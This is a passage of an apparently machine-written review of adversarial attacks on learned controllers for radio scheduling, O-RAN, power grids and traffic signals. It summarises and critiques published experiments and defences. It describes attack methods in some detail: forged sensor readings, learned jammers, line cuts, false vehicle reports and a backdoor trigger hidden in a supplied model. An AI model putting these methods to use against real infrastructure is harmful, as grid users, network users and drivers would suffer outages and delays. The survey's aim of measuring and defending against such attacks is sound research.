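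Even without a carefully designed attack, random CSI from half the users made the learned scheduler no better than one that picks users at random. Each test lasted only 500 one-millisecond slots, during which a user moving at the simulated 2.8 metres per second covers 1.4 metres. The tests therefore don't show how long one false report would keep working as the victims cross the cell. The attackers may also have had more freedom than false CSI would give them, because the formal problem lets them choose their whole observation, including an average rate that the base station records itself.

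Le and colleagues compare the learned scheduler with several conventional ones, but do not report testing the conventional ones on the false CSI. Those might have failed too, because MUSTER, an earlier attack that they cite, used false CSI to subvert a hand-written rule for selecting users. The base station also uses CSI to separate the signals of users who transmit together, so a false report could spoil a victim's reception even if the scheduler selected users well.

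In the 16-user test, the attack had the side effect of clearly lowering Jain's fairness index, which is 1 when all users have the same average rate and falls as the rates diverge. But it had no visible effect on the proportional-fairness score, which is the policy's own reward. This is probably because the score gives more credit for serving a user whose average rate has fallen. In these simulations, each new average is half the old average plus half the latest rate. A user served at a constant rate in every slot scores 1 per slot. A user served at that rate only every fourth slot scores 15 in that slot, or 3.75 per slot overall. Serving a user less often can therefore raise the score, so an operator who monitored only the reward might miss the drop in fairness.

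### False observations in an O-RAN controller

In *Unmasking Vulnerabilities*, Ergu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) attacked a policy that assigns blocks of spectrum to 40 users of four base stations. The users belong to three slices: broadband, sensors and services that need low delay. The policy runs as a third-party application in an O-RAN controller. Its training data came from 89 hours of experiments on Colosseum, a large emulator of radio networks.

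Their *policy infiltration attack* closely resembles the projected attack on power allocation. It is also white-box, has a budget of 0.01 and stops once the policy's output changes. The observation includes the base station's transmit power and queue lengths as well as CSI, so the simulated attack assumes more access than a few fake phones would give an attacker. It is compared with a baseline, the one-step fast gradient sign method.

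| Measure | No attack | One-step attack | Policy infiltration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadband rate (Mbit/s) | 3.39 | 3.01 | 2.36 |
| Sensor rate (Mbit/s) | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Low-delay rate (Mbit/s) | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Packet delivery | 82.58% | 82.01% | 22.26% |
| Successful allocations | 52,511 | 40,834 | 9,473 |

According to the paper's summary, the attack lowers user data rates by up to 40% and packet delivery by up to 77.74%. The first figure is the drop from 0.05 to 0.03 Mbit/s in the low-delay slice. Because these rates are rounded to two decimal places, the true loss could be anywhere between about 22% and 55%. The second figure is 100 minus the 22.26% delivery rate under attack, but delivery was only 82.58% before the attack, so it fell by 60 percentage points, or 73% of its original level. "Packet delivery" here means the share of attempted spectrum allocations that succeed.

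Even the corrected figures are hard to reconcile. Successful allocations fell by 82%, but the broadband slice lost only 30% of its data rate, and Ergu and colleagues do not explain how so few allocations carried so much data. They also did not test random changes of the same size or run a conventional scheduler on the same false observations. The results show that an iterative attack can do far more damage than a one-step attack on the same policy, but not how much of the weakness comes from using a learned policy.

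Researchers have since attacked O-RAN controllers in other ways. *Adversarial Attacks in AI-Driven RAN Slicing* (Tashman and Cherkaoui, 2026) mentions studies in which attackers poison a control application's training data, or a malicious cell reports false performance figures to obtain more than its share of spectrum.

### Jammers that learn

A jammer creates real interference, so it doesn't need a copy of the policy or access to its inputs. But without a copy, it can't compute the policy's gradients and has to learn where to aim by trial and error.

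*Adversarial jamming attacks and defense strategies via adaptive deep reinforcement learning* (2020) set a learned jammer against a single learned user that chooses among radio channels. Wang, Gursoy and Velipasalar (2021), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Channel Access and Power Control*, extended the idea to two transmitter-receiver pairs that choose both a channel and a power level. The jammer can block two of the four channels at a time. It overhears the data-rate feedback sent to the victims, and its reward is the negative of their total rate. It occasionally stops jamming for a slot to listen for which channels the victims are using.

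In simulation, this jammer reduced the victims' total rate almost as much as an ideal jammer that was always given their channels, and far more than one that picked channels at random. If the victims use different channels, a random choice blocks both only one time in six. The jammer needed 20,000 slots of training, while the victims needed 500,000.

The victims are vulnerable because they are predictable. Their policy stops learning once it is in use, and it tends to stay on a channel while its rewards are good. A fixed hand-written rule could be just as easy for a jammer to learn. The attack experiments include no conventional method such as random channel hopping, where the jammer could learn nothing about the next slot by listening. Wang and colleagues' defence adds some unpredictability. They found that simply retraining the victims could fail badly, so they had the victims switch between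 saved policies that behave as differently as possible.

### Slice jamming and recovery time

If a controller keeps learning during a jamming attack, the damage may continue after the jamming stops. In *How to Attack and Defend NextG Radio Access Network Slicing*, Shi, Sagduyu and colleagues (2021) simulated a base station that divides 11 blocks of spectrum among requests from 30 users. The base station uses Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that keeps a running estimate of each action's value in each situation. Each request has a weight from 1 to 5, which the base station earns if it serves the request. When a jammer blocks the transmission, the base station earns nothing and lowers its estimate of the action's value, even though the action was sound.

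The jammer also uses Q-learning. It can detect which blocks are free, and it receives one point for every request it causes to fail. It registers a success when it detects the short message a phone sends to report a failed transmission, which it can do without decoding the message. Shi and colleagues compared it with a jammer that picks blocks at random and a "myopic" one that always maximises its immediate effect.

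They proposed measuring the harm by *recovery time*, the time from the end of the jamming until the base station's reward returns to its earlier level. They pointed out that an attacker who knows the recovery time can pause to save energy or avoid detection, then start again before the network has recovered. Against the learned jammer, recovery took between 1,038 and 2,086 slots of 0.23 milliseconds, or about a quarter to half a second, depending on how many blocks the jammer could jam.

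Much of this time, however, comes from the way they measured it. They track the average reward over the last 1,000 slots, and when the jamming stops, all of those slots are jammed ones. Even if the base station returned to normal at once, the average would need about 1,000 slots to catch up. Its shortfall would shrink steadily from its largest value to zero, so the total shortfall over that time would be

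½ × 1,000 × largest shortfall.

The table compares this estimate with the reported totals for jammers that can block five of the 11 blocks. The last column is calculated from the formula.

| Jammer | Recovery time (slots) | Largest shortfall in reward | Total shortfall | Total if recovery were instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 2,038 | 2.714 | 1,410 | 1,357 |
| Myopic | 1,365 | 1.772 | 889 | 886 |
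| Random | 1,202 | 2.273 | 1,141 | 1,137 |

The reported totals are almost what they would be if recovery were instant. For the learned jammer, the difference is 53 units of reward. The base station normally earns about 3 units per slot, so the lasting damage equals roughly 17 slots of service, or 4 milliseconds. The recovery time is probably long because the average stays just below its old level, and recovery is counted as complete only when the gap closes entirely.

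The harm while the jamming lasted is much clearer. By the end of the attack, the learned jammer had cut the average reward by 90%, the random jammer by 75% and the myopic jammer by 58%. The myopic jammer did the least damage because it follows a fixed pattern, which the base station learned to avoid. Continued learning therefore helps against a predictable jammer, even though it also lets a jammer corrupt the estimates. Shi and colleagues did not test a conventional slice controller under the same jamming, so their results don't show whether learning helps or hurts overall.

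They also tested defences. The base station can stop updating its estimates when the average reward drops by 10%, or choose at random among actions that look nearly as good as the best, and phones can report failures on channels that the jammer isn't watching. In a smaller network with five blocks, combining these defences reduced the total shortfall from 418 to 321 when the jammer could jam two blocks, but raised it slightly, from 253 to 267, when it could jam only one.

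### Broken service agreements

Tashman and Cherkaoui use a similar jammer but measure how often each slice's service agreement is broken. Their simulated base station also has 11 blocks and serves three slices.

| Slice | Blocks needed | Chance of a request in each slot | Share of requests it must serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadband | 5 | 60% | 85% |
| Low delay | 3 | 40% | 95% |
| Sensors | 1 | 30% | 80% |

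A slice meets its agreement if, over the last 20 slots, the base station has served the required share of its requests and its average data rate has reached 80% of the nominal rate. The controller is a neural network that estimates the value of serving each combination of slices. Its reward adds a weight for each request served and subtracts 2 points for each slice whose agreement is broken. The jammer can jam up to five blocks per slot and receives a point for each transmission that fails.

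Without jamming, the slices almost always met their agreements. Under attack, the low-delay and sensor slices often broke theirs, at nearly the same rate, while the broadband slice was barely affected. The jammer's budget of five blocks explains this pattern, because it is enough to jam either the broadband slice alone or the other two together. Jamming broadband causes 0.6 failures per slot on average, and jamming the other two causes 0.7. If broadband requests had arrived in 75% of slots instead of 60%, jamming broadband would have caused more failures. The result is therefore not evidence that low-delay slices are inherently more exposed.

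The measure is also very sensitive. The low-delay slice makes about eight requests in 20 slots, so a single failure lowers its served share to about 88%, below the required 95%. One well-timed burst of jamming every 20 slots could keep it in violation permanently. The slice can therefore have a high violation rate whether it has lost nearly all its service or only a small part of it.

A more serious problem is that the controller has no real decision to make. The three slices need nine blocks in total and the base station has 11, so it can always serve every request. A one-line rule that does so would be optimal with or without a jammer. The jamming would break the same agreements under that rule, because it destroys the transmissions whatever the controller decides. The learned controller can only do worse than the rule, by learning to stop serving a slice whose transmissions keep failing.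 Tashman and Cherkaoui did not test such a rule or any other conventional controller, so their results do not show whether the learned controller did this.

The paper plots recovery as curves and doesn't state a recovery time for each slice. Broadband recovered fastest after the jamming stopped. The controller's reward eventually matched that of a controller that had never been attacked, so the attack did no permanent damage. Part of the delay is again built into the measure, because a failure counts against a slice for 20 slots. In the recovery experiment, all three slices were frequently in violation during the attack, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier finding that broadband was barely affected.

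A comparison with the one-line rule would be easy to run and would make recovery time much more informative. The rule has nothing to relearn, so its recovery time would show how much of the delay comes from the 20-slot window. Any further delay with the learned controller would come from the attack's lasting effect on its learning.

### Scheduling in unknown conditions

Lasting effects can also occur in schedulers that don't use neural networks. *On the Robustness of Age for Learning-Based Wireless Scheduling in Unknown Environments* (Steiger and Li, 2026) studies schedulers that learn how reliable each radio link is while guaranteeing each device a minimum rate. The usual method keeps a queue of "delivery requests" for each device. It adds requests at slightly more than the guaranteed rate and removes one whenever a packet arrives. In each slot, the scheduler favours devices with long queues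 and links that seem reliable.

The main experiment has two devices, only one of which can transmit in each slot. Each link works 90% of the time, and the scheduler guarantees the first device 0.8 packets per slot and the second 0.1. One sixth of the way through the run, the first link drops to 50% and stays there for half of the run, so the scheduler can't meet the first device's guarantee even if it serves nobody else. Meanwhile, the first device's queue grows by about 0.3 requests per slot, the scheduler keeps serving that device to shorten the queue, and the second device gets almost nothing.

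The scheduler was still neglecting the second device at the end of the run, long after the first device's link had recovered. With that link back at 90%, the first queue shrinks by only about 0.1 per slot, while the second continues to grow by 0.1. The run ends before the queues become equal, which would take as long again as the disruption lasted. A jammer could exploit this by attacking one link for a while and then stopping, because the scheduler would continue to starve the other device.

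Steiger and Li replace the length of each queue with the age of its oldest request. When a device is neglected, that age rises by one in every slot, however low the device's promised rate, so it soon catches up with the other device's. In the same experiment, this scheduler never completely neglected the second device and recovered quickly once the link improved. A test with recorded data from a real wireless network gave similar results.

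Unlike the attack studies, this work proves that the scheduler keeps every promised rate on average over a sufficiently long window if the channel conditions in each slot are drawn independently from one fixed distribution. Steiger and Li also bound how much total throughput it loses compared with the best fixed policy. These proofs do not cover sudden changes, for which the evidence is only experimental, and the experiments include no attacker. The scheduler learns about a link only from whether its packets arrive, so a device can't mislead it with false CSI. A device could still stay silent when its turn comes, which would look the same as a bad link and raise the device's priority.

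## Attacks on learned control of power grids and road traffic

The attacks on schedulers and slice controllers slowed users down or broke their service agreements. On a power grid, a controller that fails to relieve an overloaded line may lose that line and then others, until some customers have no electricity. In simulation, attackers have caused such outages within hours, and sometimes in about half an hour, by cutting lines while a learned agent was in control. Forging the agent's measurements has had less consistent effects. At traffic signals, where the usual harm is delay, reporting a simple false queue length works as well as reporting a carefully computed one.

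### The power-network competitions

Much of the grid research uses a simulator built for Learning to Run a Power Network, a series of competitions that researchers at the French grid operator RTE organise with partners. *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019) describes the first competition, held in 2019, in which agents could change only how the grid was connected. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes a harder version from late 2020, in which agents could also adjust the output of power stations, at a higher cost.

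An agent runs the simulated grid for a week in five-minute steps. At each step it receives the full state of the grid, including the flow on every line and the supply and demand at every substation. It can then reconfigure a substation, switch a line, change generation or do nothing. It may first simulate an action to check its immediate effect, as a human operator might, but it has no access to future demand.

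Lines that stay overloaded disconnect automatically, which can start a cascade. The episode ends as soon as any substation loses some of its consumption. Researchers call this loss a blackout, whether it affects one town or a whole country.

An immediate blackout scores −100, an agent that does nothing scores 0, and completing the week scores 80, with up to 20 more for cutting costs. One track of the competition included an opponent that disconnected heavily loaded lines at random times. Baidu's agent won this track with an average of 59.26 over 24 separate weeks, ahead of 46.89 for the runner-up. The winning average is below 80, so even Baidu's agent must have failed to complete some weeks. The ten best agents all tested their actions in simulation before taking them.

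The organisers kept the opponent fairly weak. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (2021), on the following year's competition, explains that a very aggressive opponent would turn the task into an unrealistic game. The opponent therefore cut one line at a time, from a list of ten. In *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025), the opponent picks its lines at random and the simulator reconnects each line after the attack. Some benchmarks have no opponent. *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) tests its agent with an opponent on a 118-node grid but without one on a 36-substation grid. A good competition score therefore shows, at most, that an agent copes with occasional plausible outages. Even these are difficult for agents, as van der Sar and colleagues confirmed in their experiments.

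### Cutting lines under the winning agents

In *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training*, Pan, Lee and colleagues (2021) replaced the weak opponent with one trained to do damage. Their main tests run for up to 864 steps, or three days, on a grid with 36 substations and 59 lines. Every 50 steps, the adversary can cut one line from about a sixth of the total. Pan and colleagues excluded lines whose loss caused an immediate blackout.

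Pan and colleagues compared three ways of choosing which line to cut. A random adversary is equally likely to cut any line on the list, and a load-weighted one is more likely to cut lines that carry more power. The third adversary is itself a reinforcement-learning policy. It observes the state of the grid, and its reward is the negative of the agent's, so it learns which cuts reduce this particular agent's reward most. Pan and colleagues call this a white-box attack, but the adversary needs only a copy of the agent to train against and doesn't compute gradients through the agent's network.

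The attacked agents, one from the Korean institute KAIST and the other from Baidu, had won the two competitions of 2020. The table shows averages over ten scenarios. The KAIST agent's scores run from −100 to 100, where 0 is again the score for doing nothing on an undisturbed grid.

| Adversary | KAIST agent: score | KAIST agent: steps survived | Baidu agent: steps survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.2 | 738 | 864 |
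| Random | −67.6 | 55 | 104 |
| Load-weighted | −69.7 | 44 | 155 |
| Learned | −80.8 | 35 | 7 |

The learned adversary was the strongest, and in most runs it needed only one cut. The Baidu agent, which never failed on the undisturbed grid, lasted 35 minutes on average against it. But random cuts did almost as much damage to the KAIST agent, which lost 109 points to them and 122 to the learned adversary. In power allocation, random changes had rarely caused a failure, so a deliberate search was essential. Losing a line is a far larger disturbance than a 28-centimetre error in position, so an ordinary test with random outages would have exposed the weakness of both grid agents.

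These attacks disturb the grid itself without falsifying its measurements, so some of the blackouts may have been unavoidable once the cut was made. Pan and colleagues did not test a conventional controller or a do-nothing agent on the same cuts, so the table cannot show how many blackouts were due to the agent.

As a defence, they trained the KAIST agent further while a fixed adversary cut lines, then tested it against all three adversaries. Each cell below gives the score, with the number of steps survived in brackets.

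| Trained against | No cuts | Random cuts | Load-weighted cuts | Learned cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 41.2 (738) | −72.1 (65) | −72.9 (44) | −76.5 (46) |
| Random adversary | 42.2 (746) | −60.2 (102) | −51.4 (141) | −85.7 (24) |
| Load-weighted adversary | 44.9 (776) | −69.3 (91) | −54.9 (108) | −82.8 (39) |
| Learned adversary | 56.3 (864) | −24.1 (308) | −16.3 (419) | −39.0 (333) |

(The first row differs slightly from the previous table because Pan and colleagues here report the lowest of three evaluations.)

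After training against the learned adversary, the agent survived the learned cuts for nearly 28 hours, up from less than four. It also did better when nobody attacked, completing all ten scenarios, so a better policy could have prevented or postponed many of the original blackouts. The agents trained against the random and load-weighted adversaries improved much less, and did worse than the original agent against learned cuts, so extra training time does not explain the gain.

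Omnes, Marot and Donnot (2020), in *Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems*, had seen a similar pattern among competition entries. Agents trained with an opponent did better whether or not they then faced one. However, the researchers had only one strong agent trained without an opponent for comparison, and they drew no firm conclusion.

The hardened KAIST agent is still far from safe. Against the learned adversary it scores −39, which is lower than the score for doing nothing on an undisturbed grid. Pan and colleagues do not report training a new adversary against the hardened agent, and doing so might reveal more damaging cuts.

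They also tested adversaries trained on one agent against a different agent. The adversary trained on the KAIST agent lowered the score of a third competition agent from 2.7 to −64.9. They conclude that keeping an agent's code secret is not a sufficient defence. But adversaries trained on two other agents lowered the KAIST agent's score to −49.2 and −23.1, which is less damage than random line cuts did. Secrecy is a poor defence here mainly because an attacker who can cut lines hardly needs to know anything about the agent.

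### Forged grid measurements

Crafted inputs, in the strict sense, change the information an agent receives about the grid without changing the grid itself. Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025), in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, built a framework for testing grid agents this way, partly because the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be robust without specifying how to measure robustness. They applied it to an existing agent that controls a 14-substation grid, over 35 episodes of up to four weeks each.

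Tjhay and colleagues' first source of errors imitates faulty sensors by setting a reading to zero or multiplying it by a random factor. Each fault lasts half an hour on average. The second is a gradient attack by somebody who can query the agent but not read its weights. The attacker nudges each measurement up and down, records how the agent's preference for its best action changes, and uses the differences to estimate the gradient. No reading may change by more than 10%, a limit taken from earlier research, which found that *state estimation*, the calculation a control room uses to check measurements against each other, does not detect changes up to that size.

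The third attacker uses reinforcement learning to decide when to attack and which readings to change. It reduced the agent's total reward, survival time and reward per action to less than 30% of their normal values. Under the gradient attack, reward and survival time stayed above 90% of normal. That attack changed fewer than two of the agent's actions in every 1,000 steps, compared with 53 for the learned attacker.

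Timing probably explains some of this difference, but the two attackers also had different capabilities. The 10% limit applies only to the learned attacker's crafted changes. The attacker can also replace readings with zero or a very large number, and a simple plausibility check could catch many such values. Tjhay and colleagues do not report how much of the damage came from each kind of change. The result shows that the agent fails badly on corrupted data, but not that an attacker could cause the same failures undetected.

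*Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (Chung and Zhang, 2026) reports a clearer effect from gradient attacks. Its agent works on a distribution network, the lower-voltage part of the grid that supplies homes and businesses. Once an hour, the agent adjusts solar inverters, batteries, capacitors and transformer settings to keep the voltage at each of 123 nodes within 5% of its nominal value. The attacker can change the voltage readings by up to 10% of nominal.

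Over 50 simulated days, voltages left the permitted range 650 times without an attack, 3,000 times under the one-step fast gradient sign attack and 5,437 times under projected gradient descent. Projected gradient descent thus raised the average from about 0.5 violations per hour to 4.5. But the one-step attack did more to reduce the agent's reward, which also counts power losses and equipment switching. Ranking the attacks by reward would therefore put the one that caused fewer violations first.

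The attack budget is large enough that a forged reading can make a normal voltage look twice as far from nominal as the rules allow, and the agent then corrects a problem that does not exist. A conventional controller might do the same with these readings, but Chung and Zhang did not test one, or test random errors of the same size.

Adversarial training worked well. An agent trained against the projected attack had no violations under either attack, and its reward without an attack was slightly better than the original agent's. An agent trained against the one-step attack still had 257 violations under the projected one. The tests used the same attack methods and budget as the training, so the zero violations apply only to those two methods at a 10% budget. A different attack might still cause violations.

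### Reversing a battery

An attacker can also reach the grid through its customers. In a *load-altering attack*, the attacker manipulates equipment that uses a lot of electricity to raise or destabilise demand. *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Broda-Milian, Dagdougui and Al-Mallah, 2024) describes attacks on an agent that charges and discharges one building's battery. The agent's inputs include the weather, electricity prices, solar generation and the battery's level. Without an attack, the agent reduces the electricity the building takes from the grid by 12%.

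Their first two attacks changed about 99% of the agent's decisions, which is a 99% attack success rate by the usual definition. But they raised consumption from 0.88 to only 0.91 and 0.93, where 1 is the level without the agent, so the building kept most of its savings. The agent chooses among 20 rates of charging and discharging, and a small change to its inputs usually moves it to a neighbouring rate.

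Steering the agent to the worst possible action at every step raised consumption to 3.27, but this required falsifying its inputs by large amounts, such as several degrees for temperature readings.

Broda-Milian and colleagues then looked for a middle way. Suppose the agent's scores are 2.0 for charging fast, 1.9 for charging a little more slowly and 1.7 for discharging. An attack that accepts any change of action has to close a gap of only 0.1, and it achieves little. Closing a gap of 0.3 makes the battery discharge when it should charge. Their attack therefore groups all the charging actions and all the discharging actions, and pushes down the difference

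highest score in the original group − highest score in the opposite group.

For an agent that outputs a single number, positive for charging and negative for discharging, the attack pushes the number towards the opposite sign.

An ordinary gradient attack that changed each input by up to 5% of its range reversed 27% of the decisions of an agent of this second kind and brought consumption to 1.02. The new attack reversed 96% and brought consumption to 1.24. The same attack brought consumption to only 0.96 for the agent with 20 fixed rates. The two agents had performed about equally well before the attack, so the operator would lose little performance by choosing the one with fixed rates.

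To make the attack harder to notice, Broda-Milian and colleagues reduced the changes to 3% or less and kept every reading within its normal range. Under these limits, consumption rose by nearly 10%. A statistical test could not distinguish the forged readings from real ones as a set, but it could distinguish their hour-to-hour changes. A defender who checks only single readings would therefore miss this attack, but might detect it by tracking the readings over time.

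Adversarial training had a less favorable trade-off here than for voltage control. It reduced the damage from every attack, but it also made the agent save less electricity on ordinary days. For some attacks that loss outweighed the gain, and Broda-Milian and colleagues do not generally recommend the method against white-box attacks on a single building.

The simulation does not model the grid beyond the building's connection to it. Broda-Milian and colleagues cite research on a model of the Polish grid in which an attacker controlling less than 5% of total demand could start a cascading failure by choosing the right moment. If each hacked building drew 10% more power, the attacker would have to hack buildings that make up half of all demand to raise the total by 5%. Many batteries reversing at once could briefly have a larger effect, but no experiment here measures it.

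### Line limits, relays and operators

A real grid has defences that do not depend on the learned policy. A *protection relay* measures the current or voltage at its own location and opens a circuit breaker when the value is dangerous. It does not use data from the control room, so forging that data cannot stop it. Relays therefore make it much less likely that a bad decision will melt a line or burn out a transformer. They protect the supply less well, because each line they disconnect leaves more power for the other lines to carry.

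The competition simulator reduces all this to one rule, which automatically disconnects overloaded lines. It also counts any lost consumption as failure. Real operators can cut off some customers to keep the rest supplied, so an event that counts as a blackout in the simulator might be only a limited outage on a real grid.

Operators also try to keep the grid out of fragile states by following the N−1 rule, which requires the grid to keep running after losing any single major component. The simulated grid in Pan and colleagues' study had lines whose loss caused an immediate blackout, and one further cut was often enough to defeat the agents. The experiments don't show whether the agents had let the grid drift into states that an operator would have avoided, or whether the benchmark has too little spare capacity for anyone to follow the rule.

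| Study | What the attacker changes | Automatic protection in the simulation | Human operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Lines in service | Overloaded lines disconnect | None |
| Tjhay and colleagues | Grid measurements | Overloaded lines disconnect | In the intended use, but not in the tests |
| Chung and Zhang | Voltage readings | None described | None described |
| Broda-Milian and colleagues | A building's sensor readings | None described; wider grid not modelled | None described |

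Tjhay and colleagues intend the agent only to advise a human dispatcher, who receives a recommendation with its predicted effect and can accept it, ask for an explanation or test another action in a simulation. Their experiments carry out the agent's choice directly, so they measure the quality of the advice but not the effect of a dispatcher who might reject it. How much the dispatcher would help depends on the attack. After a line cut, the dispatcher has correct data and usually some time to act, though perhaps only half an hour in the worst case. If the measurements are forged, the dispatcher may see the same false data as the agent, and a simulation that starts from those data will confirm the bad advice. A phone call to a substation or a second set of sensors would then be more useful than the simulation.

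### False reports at traffic signals

Some traffic-signal controllers work out how many vehicles are waiting in each lane from radio messages that the vehicles send, so any driver with a transmitter can influence the lights. In a *Sybil attack*, one attacker invents many vehicles. *Resilience-by-design in Adaptive Multi-Agent Traffic Control Systems* (2020) explains that the attacker broadcasts positions and arrival times for these false vehicles, and the controller counts them as a queue or as accumulated delay.

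*Attacking Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control Systems with Colluding Vehicles* (Qu, Tang and Ma, 2021) studies drivers who deceive traffic signals to save time. In its simulation, 493 vehicles drive on the road network of Monaco, where learned policies control 30 junctions. Thirty of the vehicles collude, and each can claim to be up to ten vehicles. A policy trained by reinforcement learning decides how many to claim at each junction.

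The colluders' average waiting time fell from 15.3 to 1.2 seconds, while everyone else's rose from 25 to 41 seconds, although that increase varied widely between runs. Most of the colluders' reduction required no learning, since those who always claimed to be ten vehicles waited 2.0 seconds on average and those who claimed a random number waited 3.1.

Qu and colleagues estimate that training the colluders could take a year or more on real roads, and they suggest updating the signal policy often enough to make that training obsolete. This defence is weaker against a driver who always claims to be ten vehicles, because that strategy requires no training. Their other main suggestion, strict certification of vehicles, deals with the false identities themselves.

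In *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control*, Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman (2026) tested more carefully how much an attacker's knowledge helps. They simulated a real junction in Cologne with its recorded traffic demand. Every ten seconds, a learned policy receives the queue length and the longest wait in eight lanes and picks one of eight signal phases. The attacker controls the reports from one approach to the junction and can add up to 20 false vehicles to each of its two lanes, but can't hide real vehicles or change reports from the other approaches.

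The attacker observes her own lanes and the signal's phases, and trains a surrogate model to predict the next phase. Because she knows nothing about traffic on the other approaches, the surrogate is right only 79% of the time, compared with 99% for one that receives every vehicle's report. She then uses her surrogate's gradients to choose how many fake vehicles to report.

| Attacker's method | Average wait (seconds, approximate) |
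|---|---|
| No attack | 5 |
| Random number of false vehicles | 10 |
| Surrogate trained on one approach | 15–16 |
| Always report the maximum | 17 |
| Full knowledge of the policy, same limits | 17 |
| Full knowledge, free to change any input | 56 |

An attacker who knew the policy's weights did no better than one who always reported the longest possible queue. The policy gives more green time to longer queues, so an attacker can tell without the weights that she should overstate the queue. Access to the inputs mattered far more, since the average wait more than tripled again when the attacker could raise or lower every input. With the surrogate, however, the attacker could choose either to disrupt the junction or to shorten the wait on her own approach.

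Saleh and colleagues conclude that the weakness lies in the reporting channel. Giving a green light to 40 more vehicles is a sensible response to the reports, and any controller that relied on them would probably do something similar. Earlier researchers had used false reports to attack a signal controller with no learned policy. A signal on a fixed timetable would be immune to false reports, but it would also not respond to real queues.

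As in the radio studies, the attacker's assumed access needs scrutiny. The attacker in Saleh and colleagues' study needs either several false identities or control of a device that reports the whole queue, and they do not claim that one authenticated vehicle can pass for 20. The junction also has no independent sensors. A camera or a sensor in the road would reveal that the extra vehicles do not exist, but the controller would then need a replacement for the false data. *MDRC* (2026) proposes a way to reconstruct a usable picture of the traffic from corrupted readings. It relies on a separate detector to recognise the corruption, but its experiments skip that step and apply the reconstruction directly to data known to be under attack.

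Even a successful attack on the Cologne junction cannot give a green light to two conflicting streams of traffic. All eight phases are free of conflicts, and three seconds of yellow precede every change, so the worst decision the policy can make is to give green to the wrong queue. Real signal cabinets commonly add a conflict monitor, a separate device that sets the lights flashing if incompatible greens appear together. If a policy could switch each lamp individually and there were no conflict monitor, the same false reports could cause collisions.

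## The view that the attacks overstate the danger

In nearly all the attacks so far, the researchers decided what the attacker knew and could change, and a sceptic can argue that these decisions explain most of the damage. Manoj and colleagues' attacker shifts the reported positions of 20 phones by 28 centimetres, each in a prescribed direction, and is much less effective without the network's weights. An attacker who altered a real radio signal would also have to allow for reflections, fading and noise, which could spoil a precisely calculated change before it reaches the receiver. A simple check such as rescaling the powers can remove much of the harm from a successful attack, and authentication can keep out fake vehicles. A conventional algorithm may also fail on the same false data, so replacing it with a learned policy may add little risk.

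Simulations alone can't settle these claims, because the claims are about real networks. O-RAN is a better test case, because its specifications define who may send data to whom and researchers have attacked it with real radios.

### Who can write to what in O-RAN

An O-RAN network has two controllers that run third-party applications. The faster one runs *xApps* and makes decisions every 10 milliseconds to one second. The slower one runs *rApps* and takes from one second to several hours. Base stations send measurements to the faster controller over an interface called E2, and the controller sends commands back over the same interface. It stores the measurements in a shared database, and the xApps take their inputs from there.

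*Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps* (Gajjar, Khoja and colleagues, 2025) and *Rogue Cell* (Aizikovich, Mimran and colleagues, 2025) describe how different parties could influence these inputs.

| Party | What it can influence | What it normally cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Phone | Its own reports, and the base station's measurements of its signal | Write to the controller's database |
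| Base station | The figures it reports about itself and its users | Change another base station's reports |
| xApp | Records in the shared database, if it has write permission | Write outside its assigned role |
| rApp | Data it processes for other rApps, and policies for the faster controller | Write outside its assigned role |
| Outside data supplier | The extra information it sends to rApps | Change the network's own measurements |
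| Outside data customer | Nothing, since it only reads network statistics | Write any data |

The specifications protect these routes by requiring each application to have a signed certificate and use encrypted connections, and by limiting its access to the data its role requires. If the operator applies these rules properly, neither a phone nor an xApp with read-only permission can rewrite the database. The sceptic is therefore right that many published attacks assume access that a well-run network would deny.

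Not every network is well run, though. Gajjar and colleagues point out that an operator may give an application more permissions than it needs, and that a trusted supplier may unknowingly ship malicious code. Most controllers don't monitor an application's behaviour after installation, so code that lies dormant during the initial checks can start later. An audit of community-developed controller software found built-in credentials and insecure default settings. A supplier that trains the model doesn't need write access, because it can hide a trigger in the model. Chen, Chin and colleagues (2026) study this attack in *Plan2Cleanse*.

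Read-only access can help an attacker too. In an experiment that Gajjar and colleagues cite, an outside data customer passed network statistics to a jammer. The jammer then had about the same effect as one that transmits constantly, but used much less energy.

### Attacks on real radio equipment

The main test case is an xApp that detects jamming. In *Experimental Study of Adversarial Attacks on ML-based xApps in O-RAN*, Sapavath, Kim and colleagues (2023) misled one by altering its data in the controller's database. They describe a laboratory testbed, but the cellular network itself was a MATLAB simulation, according to *System-level Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Intelligence in O-RAN* by Chiejina, Kim and colleagues (2024). Chiejina and colleagues ran their own attack over the air, using software-defined radios as one base station, one phone and one jammer.

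The xApp uses a neural network to detect a jammer from either a spectrogram, an image of the signal's strength over time and frequency, or four measurements such as the error rate. If it finds a jammer, the base station adapts the phone's transmission rate to the conditions. Otherwise, the base station uses the highest rate available. The attacker is a second xApp that can write to the database and knows the neural network's weights. It alters the records to hide the jammer, so the phone keeps sending at a rate that the jammed channel can't carry.

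With a perturbation budget of 0.1, the xApp's accuracy fell from 98% to 0% on spectrograms and from 97.9% to 3.7% on measurements. In three-minute tests with the jammer on for the second half, the phone's throughput fell and its error rate rose, though the results appear only as curves. The one-step attack did slightly more harm than the five-step one, which Chiejina and colleagues attribute to the five-step attack taking longer to alter the latest record.

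The experiment shows that an attacker with the right access can mislead a learned application in a running network. It is weaker evidence about crafted inputs, because an attacker who can rewrite the database doesn't need them. She could replace the current record with one from before the jamming began, which would fool any detector relying on the database, learned or not. The damage also requires a strong jammer and a base station that stops adapting its rate when the xApp reports no jamming. Conventional base stations adapt the rate all the time, so a wrong answer from the xApp would not affect them in this way.

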